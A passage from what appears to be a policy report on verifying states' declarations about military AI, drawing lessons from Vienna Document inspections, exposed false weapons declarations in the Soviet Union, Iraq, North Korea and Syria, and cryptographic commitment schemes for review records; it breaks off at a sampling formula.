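A state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, rounded up, so a state with 300 units must accept five visits and a state with 301 must accept six. No single country can claim more than a fifth of the quota, so when the quota is five, a different country must make each visit. A government friendly to the state being visited can use up one of the five.

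Five visits are enough to make widespread lying risky. If the state has given false figures for 30 of its 300 units, visitors who choose five units at random have a 41% chance of picking at least one of the 30. If only three entries are false, the chance falls to 5%. Evaluation visits go only to declared units, so they have no chance of reaching a unit that the state left off the list. Area inspections can test whether the list is complete, but three a year is very few for a country the size of Russia.

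According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, states carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. Visits continued at first after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. By that October, 27 states had taken part in 19 inspections or visits in Ukraine, and 11 states had taken part in five in Russia, but nobody could inspect the parts of Ukraine outside its government's control.

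### Staying below the threshold

Russia and Belarus hold a large joint exercise called Zapad ("West") every few years. For Zapad 2017 they declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have obliged them to invite observers. They also declared about 250 tanks and 200 artillery pieces (NATO, 2017), both below the limits. Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus* (2017) reports that Belarus notified the other states on 2 August, 43 days before the exercise began and one day before the deadline. Russia gave no notice of its own part, which it said involved 2,500 troops.

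Outsiders disagreed widely about the exercise's true size. Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, reports NATO's claim that nearly 100,000 troops took part between the Arctic and eastern Ukraine. Russia's ambassador to NATO objected to how the alliance counted. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* calls a German forecast of 100,000 massively exaggerated and Russia's claim of fewer than 13,000 "certainly false". The Carnegie Endowment warned that the higher figure could become a lasting myth.

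The most useful estimate is much smaller. *Zapad-2017*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, identified the regiments that took part openly on Russian territory and added up their strengths. The result was about 4,700 troops instead of 2,500, which brings the total to at least 14,900. That total is above the threshold, and it does not depend on which other exercises are counted as part of Zapad.

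The larger estimates do depend on that decision. The Vienna Document counts troops who take part in the same exercise under a single operational command, so a state can hold several exercises at once under different commands and have them counted separately. War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes Russia doing this in three successive annual exercises. It adds that Russian troops often start well before the declared dates and finish well after.

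Russia has sometimes published much higher troop figures after an exercise than it announced beforehand. *Zapad-2017* (2017), another RUSI article, reports that officials announced 8,000 troops for an exercise in 2008 and later put the number at 15,000. For Zapad 2021, Belarus declared 12,800 troops on its territory, 200 below the threshold, while the Russian defence ministry advertised a total of about 200,000. Some Western analysts thought this total was inflated. A government may want to understate its numbers to inspectors and overstate them to rival militaries, so neither figure is a reliable estimate.

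Snap exercises offer a legal way around the rules. If the troops had no warning, the state need not give 42 days' notice, and it must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. On 14 January 2022 Russia ordered troops in eastern Siberia and the Far East to move across the country in a snap readiness test, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, Jan. 7-14, 2022* (2022). Their bases were outside the area the Vienna Document covers, and units from Russia's Eastern Military District were soon in Belarus.

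A host can also refuse a visit. Latvia planned to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk areas of western Russia from 24 January 2022, to check whether Russia had enough troops there to require notice. Russia refused on 21 January, citing Covid-19. Three days later its defence ministry announced that four Latvian inspectors had arrived, but this was untrue, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Russia’s Defence Ministry declines Latvian OSCE inspection* (2022). Latvia had admitted Russian officers on similar missions weeks earlier, despite its own Covid restrictions.

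An honest state might also have cited the pandemic, so Russia's refusal was weaker evidence. But the excuse was not very convincing, because Russia was moving very large numbers of its own soldiers around the country at the time.

### The requests of February 2022

On 9 February 2022 Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia formally asked Belarus to explain a joint exercise with Russia called Union Resolve. Two days later Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troops near the Ukrainian border. Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) noted that Russia was unlikely to give a substantive answer.

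Belarus took part in the process and replied on 11 February, but the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence (2022) found the answers incomplete, and a meeting on 14 February did not settle the matter. The records of the next meeting, the OSCE's *84th Joint Meeting of the PC and the FSC* (2022), show that Belarus had still not provided the number of troops, their main weapons or the date the Russians would go home. Belarus maintained that the exercise was below the thresholds, but Lithuania pointed out that a Belarusian general had publicly said almost all of Belarus's armed forces would take part.

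Belarus did admit in its reply that some of the Russian units in the country were performing tasks outside the exercise. That gave the Baltic states a specific question to pursue, but they got no proper answer.

Belarus had also refused a Latvian inspection under a separate bilateral agreement, again citing Covid-19, and then invited observers to the last days of the exercise (Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Arms control experts of Belarusian Defence Ministry pay visit to Latvia* (2022)). Lithuanian and Latvian officers watched troops at a range in the Brest region on 19 February. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence welcomed the invitation but insisted that voluntary measures could not replace agreed ones. The host of a voluntary visit chooses the place and the day. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay.

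Russia answered Ukraine on 14 February, a day late. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* quotes Maria Zakharova, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that Russia was conducting no significant activity that required notice and would therefore attend no meetings. Russia attended neither the consultations nor the joint meeting on 18 February.

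That meeting, recorded in the OSCE's *85th Joint Meeting of the PC and the FSC* (2022), took place six days before Russia invaded. Ukraine estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the border and in Crimea. The United States estimated 169,000 to 190,000, but also counted internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. Even the lowest of these figures is 14 times the threshold for giving notice. Sweden objected that a state being questioned has no right to decide for itself whether its neighbours' concern is justified.

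The procedure put on record a Russian denial that other governments could immediately compare with satellite images. It also gave Russia an easy way to reassure its neighbours if the build-up had been an ordinary exercise, so its refusal to do so was a warning. But the troop estimates came from national intelligence and other outside sources, because no inspector had been able to count the troops. The refusal also could not show whether Russia meant to attack or only to frighten Ukraine into concessions. The other states could recommend that Russia open the area and withdraw, but Russia could ignore them. They had made recommendations during an earlier build-up in April 2021, and Ukraine told the meeting that more troops had followed.

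### Participation since the invasion

In 2023 Russia refused to take part in the yearly exchange of information. Mamul.am, an Armenian news site citing the Arms Control Association, reports that 50 states, or 88% of the membership, had supplied their information by that February. That rate is far higher than for either UN return, but the exchange lacked information on Russia's army, which most of the other members worry about.

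Searches found no published count for 2025 or 2026, and no sign that Russia has resumed reporting. Belarus still makes some use of the system. For the Zapad exercise in September 2025, it said about 7,000 troops were on its territory and let officers from 23 countries observe, including the United States. President Putin put the total for the whole exercise at 100,000.

### What carries over to AI

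*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) considers how states could adapt these rules. Miotto thinks states are unlikely to let rivals inspect AI software, partly because an inspection could reveal its weaknesses and partly because nobody is sure how to verify that such software works as intended. States are also unlikely to update the Vienna Document itself soon, given the loss of trust since the invasion.

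Miotto therefore recommends voluntary measures that focus on doctrine, budgets and hardware. States could include military AI in the information they exchange on defence plans. They could use the document's existing contact points after an accident, such as a drone flying into a neighbour's airspace because its navigation failed. They could also demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to one another, as they already should with new types of tank. OSCE members set some precedent for this approach when they adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security between 2013 and 2016.

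A demonstration would show only what a vehicle can do that day, on a course the host chose. Visits under the Vienna Document work because a brigade's 31 tanks are at a known barracks, where an officer can count them. But an AI model can be in thousands of places at once. The right to update a drone fleet's software may belong to a few engineers with passwords, possibly at a private company, and a visitor could count every drone without learning who those engineers are.

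The methods of evasion would carry over more easily. If an agreement allowed visits only for fleets of more than 100 autonomous drones, an army could avoid them by dividing 300 drones among four commands. The agreement should count together all drones that run versions of the same software. An urgent waiver could serve the same purpose as a snap exercise by letting a weapon into service before anyone has reviewed it. Visitors should therefore be able to see the waiver file within, say, 30 days. A host that cannot receive visitors should have to offer another date within a month, and a second refusal should suspend its certificate. Russia could have ignored such a rule too, but other states would not have had to argue about what its refusal meant.

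### A visit to a review office

A visitor to a review office can count its staff, files and recorded decisions. For example, State A's sample return in the previous section listed 22 reviewing posts. Excluding cyber tools, for which State A withheld the numbers, the return also listed 12 approvals, one refusal, two withdrawals, 17 exemptions and one waiver. Each of these 33 entries should have a file.

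Three visitors might give five days' notice and spend one 12-hour day at the office, where the host could cover technical passages in the files. The visitors would check whether the office matches its return. Peer reviewers would separately judge whether its standards are good enough.

| Part of the visit | What it could confirm | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the staff and see the list of posts | Most of the 22 posts exist and have people in them | Whether those people can resist a general in wartime |
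| Draw six of the 33 files by lot | Each has a date, reasons, test results and signatures | Whether the file describes the weapon accurately |
| Question the official who refused a weapon | The office has said no, and the official can explain why | Whether the program continued under another name |
| Read the reasons for an exemption | Someone applied the definition and recorded the argument | Whether soldiers use the weapon as the file assumes |
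| Give staff an invented case, such as an update that lets a drone choose targets | They recognise that the update needs a new review | Whether engineers tell them about real updates |

If the briefing, interviews and invented case took four hours, the visitors would have 80 minutes for each of the six files. Random choice works better here than with tank regiments because there are few files. If three of the 33 were missing or obviously fabricated, the visitors would have a 46% chance of drawing at least one of them, compared with 5% for three false entries among 300 units. But a well-made forgery could pass, and State A would have five days to prepare one. The visitors should therefore draw the files after they arrive, and return to some of the same cases in later years to check whether the account has changed.

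All of these checks start from the office's own list, so they cannot find a program that the list omits. Evaluation visits have the same weakness. Auditors address a similar problem by also working backwards, from the goods in the warehouse to the accounts. Visitors to an ordinary military unit could note the type of each armed drone they see, then ask the review office for that type's file or exemption record. A missing record would reveal a weapon that had bypassed review. This method would work for drones in a hangar, if the host agreed to show them, but not for targeting software on a classified server, which no visitor would see.

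## Testing a declaration: how false ones were exposed

To find what a state left out of its declaration, an outsider needs evidence the state did not select. Past declarations about biological, nuclear and chemical weapons show where such evidence came from and how long it took to appear. Four of the declarations described here were false. Two others, South Africa's and Iraq's from 2002, were largely true, but other governments believed only South Africa's.

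### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that has no inspectors, and maintained that it complied. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1987, the convention's parties exchanged yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union did not admit to an offensive program in its reports.

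The Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines. The anthrax in the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military hid the nature of the outbreak even from local health authorities, who might otherwise have saved more lives.

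News of the outbreak reached the West that autumn. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. This evidence was consistent with an accident but did not prove one. The Moscow Times reports that Soviet officials continued to blame bad meat or natural causes for ten years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the case, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible.

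Better evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. Russia's declaration under the convention that year acknowledged an offensive program that had lasted until March 1992. Both statements came 13 years after the outbreak and 17 years after the convention took effect.

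*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. The team relied partly on interviews with families and on autopsy material that local pathologists had hidden from the KGB.

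Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never reached Russia's military laboratories. The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention had not exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, but they gave Russia an occasion to admit it, because in 1991 the parties had added a question about past offensive work. A declaration on military AI could usefully include a similar question, since a new government may be willing to admit what its predecessor did.

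### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq denied ever having an offensive biological program, but it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, and had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads before the war.

UNSCOM made its breakthrough with a material balance, which compares what a country acquired with what it can show it used or still has. The material was growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of it before 1991, and inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. That left 20 tonnes to explain. Iraq claimed a medical use, but *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* notes that Iraq bought far more than that use would have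 required, and that the paperwork it produced was forged.

Growth medium is a legal product that every hospital buys, so no single purchase would have been revealing. The evidence lay in the total quantities, and some of those figures came from outside Iraq. In December 1994 UNSCOM asked several governments about sales to Baghdad. According to intelligence experts cited by JTA, a Jewish news agency, Israel then supplied copies of records showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq ten tons of the medium in the 1980s. By then UNSCOM had reached "a firm assessment" that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong", as quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

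In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, but still denied putting them into weapons. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then gave inspectors a large cache of documents. By 13 October the head of UNSCOM had reported that Iraq had filled biological munitions and prepared them for use (*Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*).

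Iraq kept up the lie about its biological weapons for about four years. Trade records forced it to admit production, but it acknowledged the weapons themselves only after a defection. UN sanctions stayed in place, and inspectors supervised the destruction of the main biological plant in 1996. In 1999, UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, reported that it still could not draw up a full material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance.

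### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. It declared less than 100 grams of separated plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Its officials told inspectors that all of it came from a single reprocessing campaign in 1990. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

The inspectors could date that step from the plutonium itself. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the number of years since reprocessing is:

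t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R)

A ratio of 0.05 means about one year has passed, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. If North Korea had run only one campaign, all the samples should have been the same age. The IAEA instead found evidence of three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A separate check compared the plutonium with the plant's liquid waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium, so a product and its waste should have the same mix. The IAEA found that the declared plutonium and the waste did not match. To hide the mismatch, North Korea would have had to foresee both tests and alter every surface and tank that the inspectors sampled.

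The samples exposed the false declaration within months, but they showed only that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, not how much more, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms, according to a history of the IAEA on a United Nations website. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) used intelligence as well as inspection results to put the possible total at 6 to 13 kilograms. The Nautilus Institute later considered about 10 kilograms a reasonable upper limit. Either amount could be enough for one or two bombs.

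The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites that might have settled the question. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023), which carries out inspections under the treaty, reports that Syria submitted its declaration on 23 October. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 and were destroyed abroad. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

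That part of the declaration was real, but Syria had left things out. In July 2014 it disclosed a plant for making the poison ricin, which it had not declared the previous autumn (Fox News). An OPCW team examined the gaps with Syrian officials, using samples, documents and interviews. In response, Syria acknowledged another production facility, four more research sites, work on five undeclared agents and several thousand undeclared munitions, according to OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*. The OPCW also concluded from samples and other evidence that nerve agents had been produced or weapons had been filled at one disputed site, but Syria denied this (Al-Bab (2020)).

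The Syrian government also exposed its false declaration by using chemical weapons. In 2017 its forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, which it had supposedly given up three years before. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights. By early 2025 Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, and 19 issues were still unresolved (Global Issues' *Post-Assad Syria faces critical test over eliminating chemical weapons* (2025)).

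The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new one let inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and thousands of pages of documents, at some of the undeclared sites. In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first Syrian chemical munitions it had seen destroyed since 2014 (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). The bombs were empty but of the type that the American delegate linked to the Khan Shaykhun attack. Inspectors found more suspected equipment in early November, Syria's state news agency reported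 (Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026)).

Russia told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had dragged out the Syrian case for more than ten years for political reasons. That complaint is hard to sustain because the discoveries confirmed that the undeclared munitions the OPCW had been asking about existed.

The first corrections to Syria's declaration took nine months, but it is still incomplete after 13 years. Syria regained its treaty rights in July 2026. Its new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages, yet its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). He attributes some of the difficulty to Israeli airstrikes and the wider conflict. Before a January visit to the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared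 cylinders vanished from a location that Syria itself had reported to the OPCW.

### Two declarations that were largely true

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. It did not mention that it had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, because it had already dismantled them and the agreement covered only the material. According to the Belfer Center, other governments had long suspected a weapons program, so the IAEA's members asked for a check that the declaration was complete. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons on 24 March 1993.

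Checking the claim was difficult because South Africa had destroyed many of the program's records. It compensated by giving the IAEA thousands of pages of other documents (South African History Online) and inviting inspectors to every site connected with the program (*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, 2023). The IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to its team after de Klerk's speech, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who had all worked on the agency's safeguards. Inspectors could use the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it had made, then compare the estimate with the actual stock. In August 1994, almost three years after the declaration, the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the weapons.

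Iraq had much less success with a declaration that was true on its main point. On 7 December 2002 it gave the UN about 12,000 pages to show that it had no banned weapons and no programs to make them (Burns and Sanger, *Iraq Says Report to the U.N. Shows No Banned Arms*, 2002). After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles. The Arms Control Association reported in October 2004, when their findings came out, that they had also found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear program after 1991. Some old munitions turned up over the years, so the declaration was not correct in every detail.

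Few governments outside Iraq believed its declaration. Iraq had destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 without inspectors present and could not document what had happened. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in 2002, said in Baghdad that "the production of mustard gas is not like marmalade" and that "you have to keep some records" (MEED). The American ambassador complained that the declaration left scores of questions from 1998 unanswered (DVIDS's *Iraq Declaration 'Totally Fails' to Meet U.N. Requirements*). British intelligence concluded within eleven days that the new material did not change its assessment, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

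Blix's demand was reasonable, but missing records were weak evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq would have had no records of destroying its weapons if it had kept them, but it also had none after destroying them in a hurry. Kamel had also told the UN in 1995 that the weapons no longer existed. Governments cited his defection as proof that Iraq lied, but gave this statement much less attention.

A state that retires a military AI system should therefore document this as it happens. It could keep the withdrawal order, a list of the units that had the system and signed confirmation from each, and let a foreign witness watch the army remove the system from a sample of vehicles. This evidence would not prove that no copy remains, but if another government asked about the system ten years later, the state would be better placed to answer than Iraq was.

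### Lies, omissions and mistakes

Each declaration can fail on correctness, on completeness or on both, and the reason is not always dishonesty.

| Declaration | What was incorrect | What was missing | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1979–1992** | The cause of the anthrax outbreak | The offensive program | Lie, though some doctors and diplomats who repeated it may have believed it |
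| **Iraq, 1991–1995** | The use of the growth medium | The biological weapons program | Lie, supported by forged papers |
| **North Korea, 1992** | The number of reprocessing campaigns | An unknown quantity of plutonium | Almost certainly a lie |
| **Syria, 2013–2024** | The work done at some declared sites | Munitions, agents and facilities | Mostly lies, perhaps with some poor record-keeping |
| **South Africa, 1991** | Nothing important | The history of the weapons | Deliberate silence about something it had no duty to declare |
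| **Iraq, 2002** | Little on the main point | Proof of what had happened to old stocks | Lost or missing records, and a habit of secrecy |

Inspectors who exposed false declarations usually caught an incorrect statement first, then used it to look for what was missing. When they found that North Korea had carried out more than the one reprocessing campaign it declared, they asked how much plutonium the others had produced. Iraq's false account of its growth medium led them to its biological weapons. A list without explanations would have given them less to test. A certificate for military AI should therefore require the state to explain some of its figures, for example by giving the dates on which a system entered review, passed its tests and reached the troops. An invoice or a soldier's recollection could then contradict any of those dates.

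It is harder to tell whether an error was deliberate. Forged documents show that it was, as in Iraq. A state that reports a forgotten system before anyone asks is probably honest, whereas Syria tended to admit things only after inspectors had confronted it with evidence. Errors that consistently favor the state can also suggest intent. If honest counting mistakes are equally likely to favor a state or count against it, the chance that ten corrected mistakes all favored it is about one in a thousand. This test works for figures but not for missing items, because an honest official is much more likely to forget a system than to invent one.

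Honest omissions will be common with military AI. A contractor may add target recognition to a camera without telling the ministry, or a brigade may use planning software to choose targets. The certificate should give states a period, say the first 90 days, to add forgotten systems without penalty. After that, the international body could record whether a state made each correction before or after an outsider asked a question. Without this distinction, officials who find an omission would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

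### The traces that military AI leaves

Most of the evidence that exposed these declarations has some equivalent in military AI, though usually a weaker one.

| Means of exposure | Where it worked | Closest trace from military AI | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Samples** | North Korea, Syria | Captured drones and the software in them; electricity use and heat at data centres | Software that stays on a secure network; what the electricity was for |
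| **Trade records** | Iraq in 1995 | Chip purchases; contracts for cloud computing, data and test ranges | Smuggled or home-made chips; small models that need few of them |
| **Defectors and leaks** | Soviet Union, Iraq in 1995 | Engineers, reviewers and contractors' staff who leave or talk to the press | Small teams, and programs that each person knows only in part |
| **Intelligence** | Sverdlovsk; North Korea's waste sites | Intercepts, stolen files, job advertisements, new data centres | Evidence that nobody has a reason to look for |
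| **Open archives** | South Africa; Syria since 2024 | Review files, software version histories, training logs | Whatever officials have deleted, and everything until the state agrees to open them |
| **Use or accident** | Khan Shaykhun; Sverdlovsk | Attacks under jamming, or on the wrong targets | Software that only advises an officer |

#### Chips and electricity

Chips are the closest equivalent to growth medium for military AI. Suppose a country imports 100,000 advanced chips, its civilian data centres hold 70,000 and its army declares 10,000, leaving 20,000 unaccounted for. If those chips are running, they need about 28 megawatts (1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling), roughly the average demand of 23,000 American homes. Power company records or satellite heat sensors might reveal where they are.

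But the result would show only that the country has undeclared computing power, not what the chips are for. Once a model exists, a drone may be able to run it on a cheap processor. A country can also rent computing abroad, which creates a contract but no import. The balance worked in Iraq because a tonne of growth medium can be in only one place and bacteria use it up. No one could draw up such a balance for AI models, because anyone with access can copy them.

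This makes chip records useful mainly for testing a state's claim that it has no large military AI training program. They would be almost no help in checking whether an existing program follows its review rules, though contracts might be more useful for that. An army that certifies six months of testing for a drone should have paid for a range, targets and fuel during those months, and outside companies would hold some of the bills.

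#### People

Insiders can reveal hidden programs and skipped reviews and explain what the documents mean, but they are an unreliable safeguard. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, yet about 15 years passed before a senior scientist defected. If it employed 15,000 people on average, that is one such defection per 225,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 200 engineers would have one defection in more than a thousand years.

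The estimate is crude because it rests on one case in a closed country, where most employees knew little about the program as a whole. AI engineers change employers often, many have worked abroad, and one of them could take a complete set of review files out on a memory card. But a secret AI program may need far fewer people who know about it than a secret weapons factory does, so a rival shouldn't count on a defector like Pasechnik or Kamel.

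#### Archives and intelligence

Digital archives could be better than paper ones for checking a declaration, because software developers normally keep a dated history of every change. An honest state could use that history to reconstruct when a drone gained the ability to select targets. But an administrator can rewrite or delete a log in seconds, whereas nobody can alter the rate at which isotopes decay. Investigators in Syria are still finding bombs that officials hid before 2024. A hidden AI program might leave nothing to find if its staff erased the servers before leaving.

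Sverdlovsk also shows a limit of intelligence, since American analysts already had the images and intercepts but needed a newspaper story to make sense of them. The American order of June 2026 to collect intelligence on foreign AI policies gives analysts a reason to look, but they will still need to know which office or weapon to examine, and a detailed certificate can identify it. If a state names the office that reviews its drones, a foreign agency can check whether that office has any staff.

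#### Behaviour in war

A weapon's behaviour may be the hardest evidence to hide, because the enemy sees it. A drone that keeps finding moving targets under total jamming probably chooses them itself. However, the rival learns this only after being attacked. Exposure also depends on the state using the capability where others can observe it, so a weapon held back for a major war would not be detected this way.

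Accidents are more relevant to a claim of safe practice. After a drone attacks a village, the army may blame its operator or enemy jamming, much as Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. A single incident may fit either the army's account or a software fault. Investigators could look for a pattern that the official account would not produce, as Meselson and colleagues did with the Sverdlovsk victims. If mistaken attacks rose in several brigades within days of the same software update, operator error would be an unlikely cause. To check this, outsiders could often get the dates of the attacks from witnesses, but they would probably have to get the date of the update from the army.

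## Choosing evidence that shows oversight without showing capability

Outsiders exposed the false declarations described in the last section using evidence that the state had not selected. A state that wants rivals to believe its certificate can also release its own evidence, and rivals may trust it less if it withholds evidence it could have safely published. The state needs records that show its reviewers doing their job but do not help an enemy defeat its weapons.

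### Eight kinds of evidence

The table ranks what a state could release, from least to most revealing.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it gives away | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Rule texts** | The rule exists on paper | Very little | Ignore the rule, or override it with a secret order |
| **2. Organisation charts and budgets** | An office outside the programs has staff and money | Names for foreign spies to target | List posts that nobody fills |
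| **3. Counts of reviews, refusals and waivers** | The office makes decisions and sometimes refuses | The pace of new programs | Split one program into many reviews; refuse weapons that nobody wanted |
| **4. Incident summaries** | Somebody notices failures and records them | Recurring faults, and roughly where the systems operate | Report trivial faults and leave out serious ones |
| **5. Test methods** | Testers know which faults to look for | The conditions the army expects to fight in, and those it has not tested | Describe tests that nobody ran |
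| **6. Redacted review files** | A particular system went through particular steps | The system's existence and timetable | Write the file afterwards; black out the damaging parts |
| **7. Demonstrations on a stand-in system** | A safeguard, such as a stop command, can work | How operators control the real system | Build a stand-in that is safer than the real system |
| **8. System logs** | What one system did, moment by moment | Tactics, sensor performance and weaknesses | Edit the log, or release one from a different version |

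The order is approximate, since a budget that shows a sudden rise in spending on underwater drones could reveal more than a method for testing a stop button. In general, evidence about the office is safe to release but proves little about any particular weapon. Counts of refusals and waivers offer the best trade-off on the list, because they show how the office behaves without naming a weapon.

Test results are easy to misread. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that confidence in a system needs a claim, evidence and an argument that connects the two, because testers examine one article under particular conditions. If a state announced that a drone had hit the right target in 98% of tests, readers would still need to know whether the army fields the same version and uses it in similar conditions. The state could often show that the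 fielded version is the tested one without releasing the 98% figure.

Evidence about procedure is also easier to agree on than evidence about whether a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Two honest experts who disagree about a model's safety should still be able to agree on whether a lawyer signed the review before the first live test.

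### Fixing records now and opening them later

A file about a 2027 review is weak evidence if officials could have written it in 2029. A cryptographic commitment removes that possibility. The state publishes a digital fingerprint of its records when it makes them, and later opens selected records to agreed readers:

1. The review office finishes a record and adds a long random number to it. Without this number, a reader could compute the fingerprint of every likely version of a short record and see which one matched. If the record held only a date in 2027 and the word "approved" or "refused", this would take at most 730 guesses.
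2. The office runs the record through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a very different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of the Book of Genesis, which one common function reduces to 64 characters.
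3. The office joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one fingerprint remains. With 1,024 records, this takes ten rounds.
4. The office sends the final fingerprint to the international body, which publishes it with the date.
5. Later, the readers choose a record. The office gives them the record, its random number and the ten other fingerprints they need to recompute the final one. If their result matches the published fingerprint, nobody has changed the record since. The other 1,023 records stay hidden.

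*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a scheme of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites early in any talks, but for North Korea such a list could become a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would hand over a single fingerprint at the start and reveal sites one at a time as the talks progressed. Inspectors would also supply a random number for each record, to prove that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number. The published fingerprint would prove that the records existed by the date of publication, so the random numbers and the fingerprint together would show roughly when North Korea made the commitment.

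The closest working model for a review office is a system that tracks nuclear warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes how the owner logs each time it moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead and sends the other side a fingerprint of the entry. Each entry has 11 fields, including the location, the operation and the fingerprint of the previous entry, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. At agreed intervals, each side can ask the other to reveal chosen fields. If a blizzard delays a warhead train beyond the permitted time, the owner must flag an exception and explain it. A state could report waivers of its AI rules in the same way. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which first proposed the system, showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

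Researchers have produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older hash function. A flaw of this kind might let a state replace a bad record with a good one. Perry's system combines an American function with a Russian one so that a cheat would have to break both. Philippe and colleagues propose that the state redo its commitments with a new combination if doubts arise about a function.

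### How many records to open

Opening every record would give away too much, so readers open a random sample, which they draw only after the state has published its fingerprint. If a share f of the committed records is false and readers open n of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

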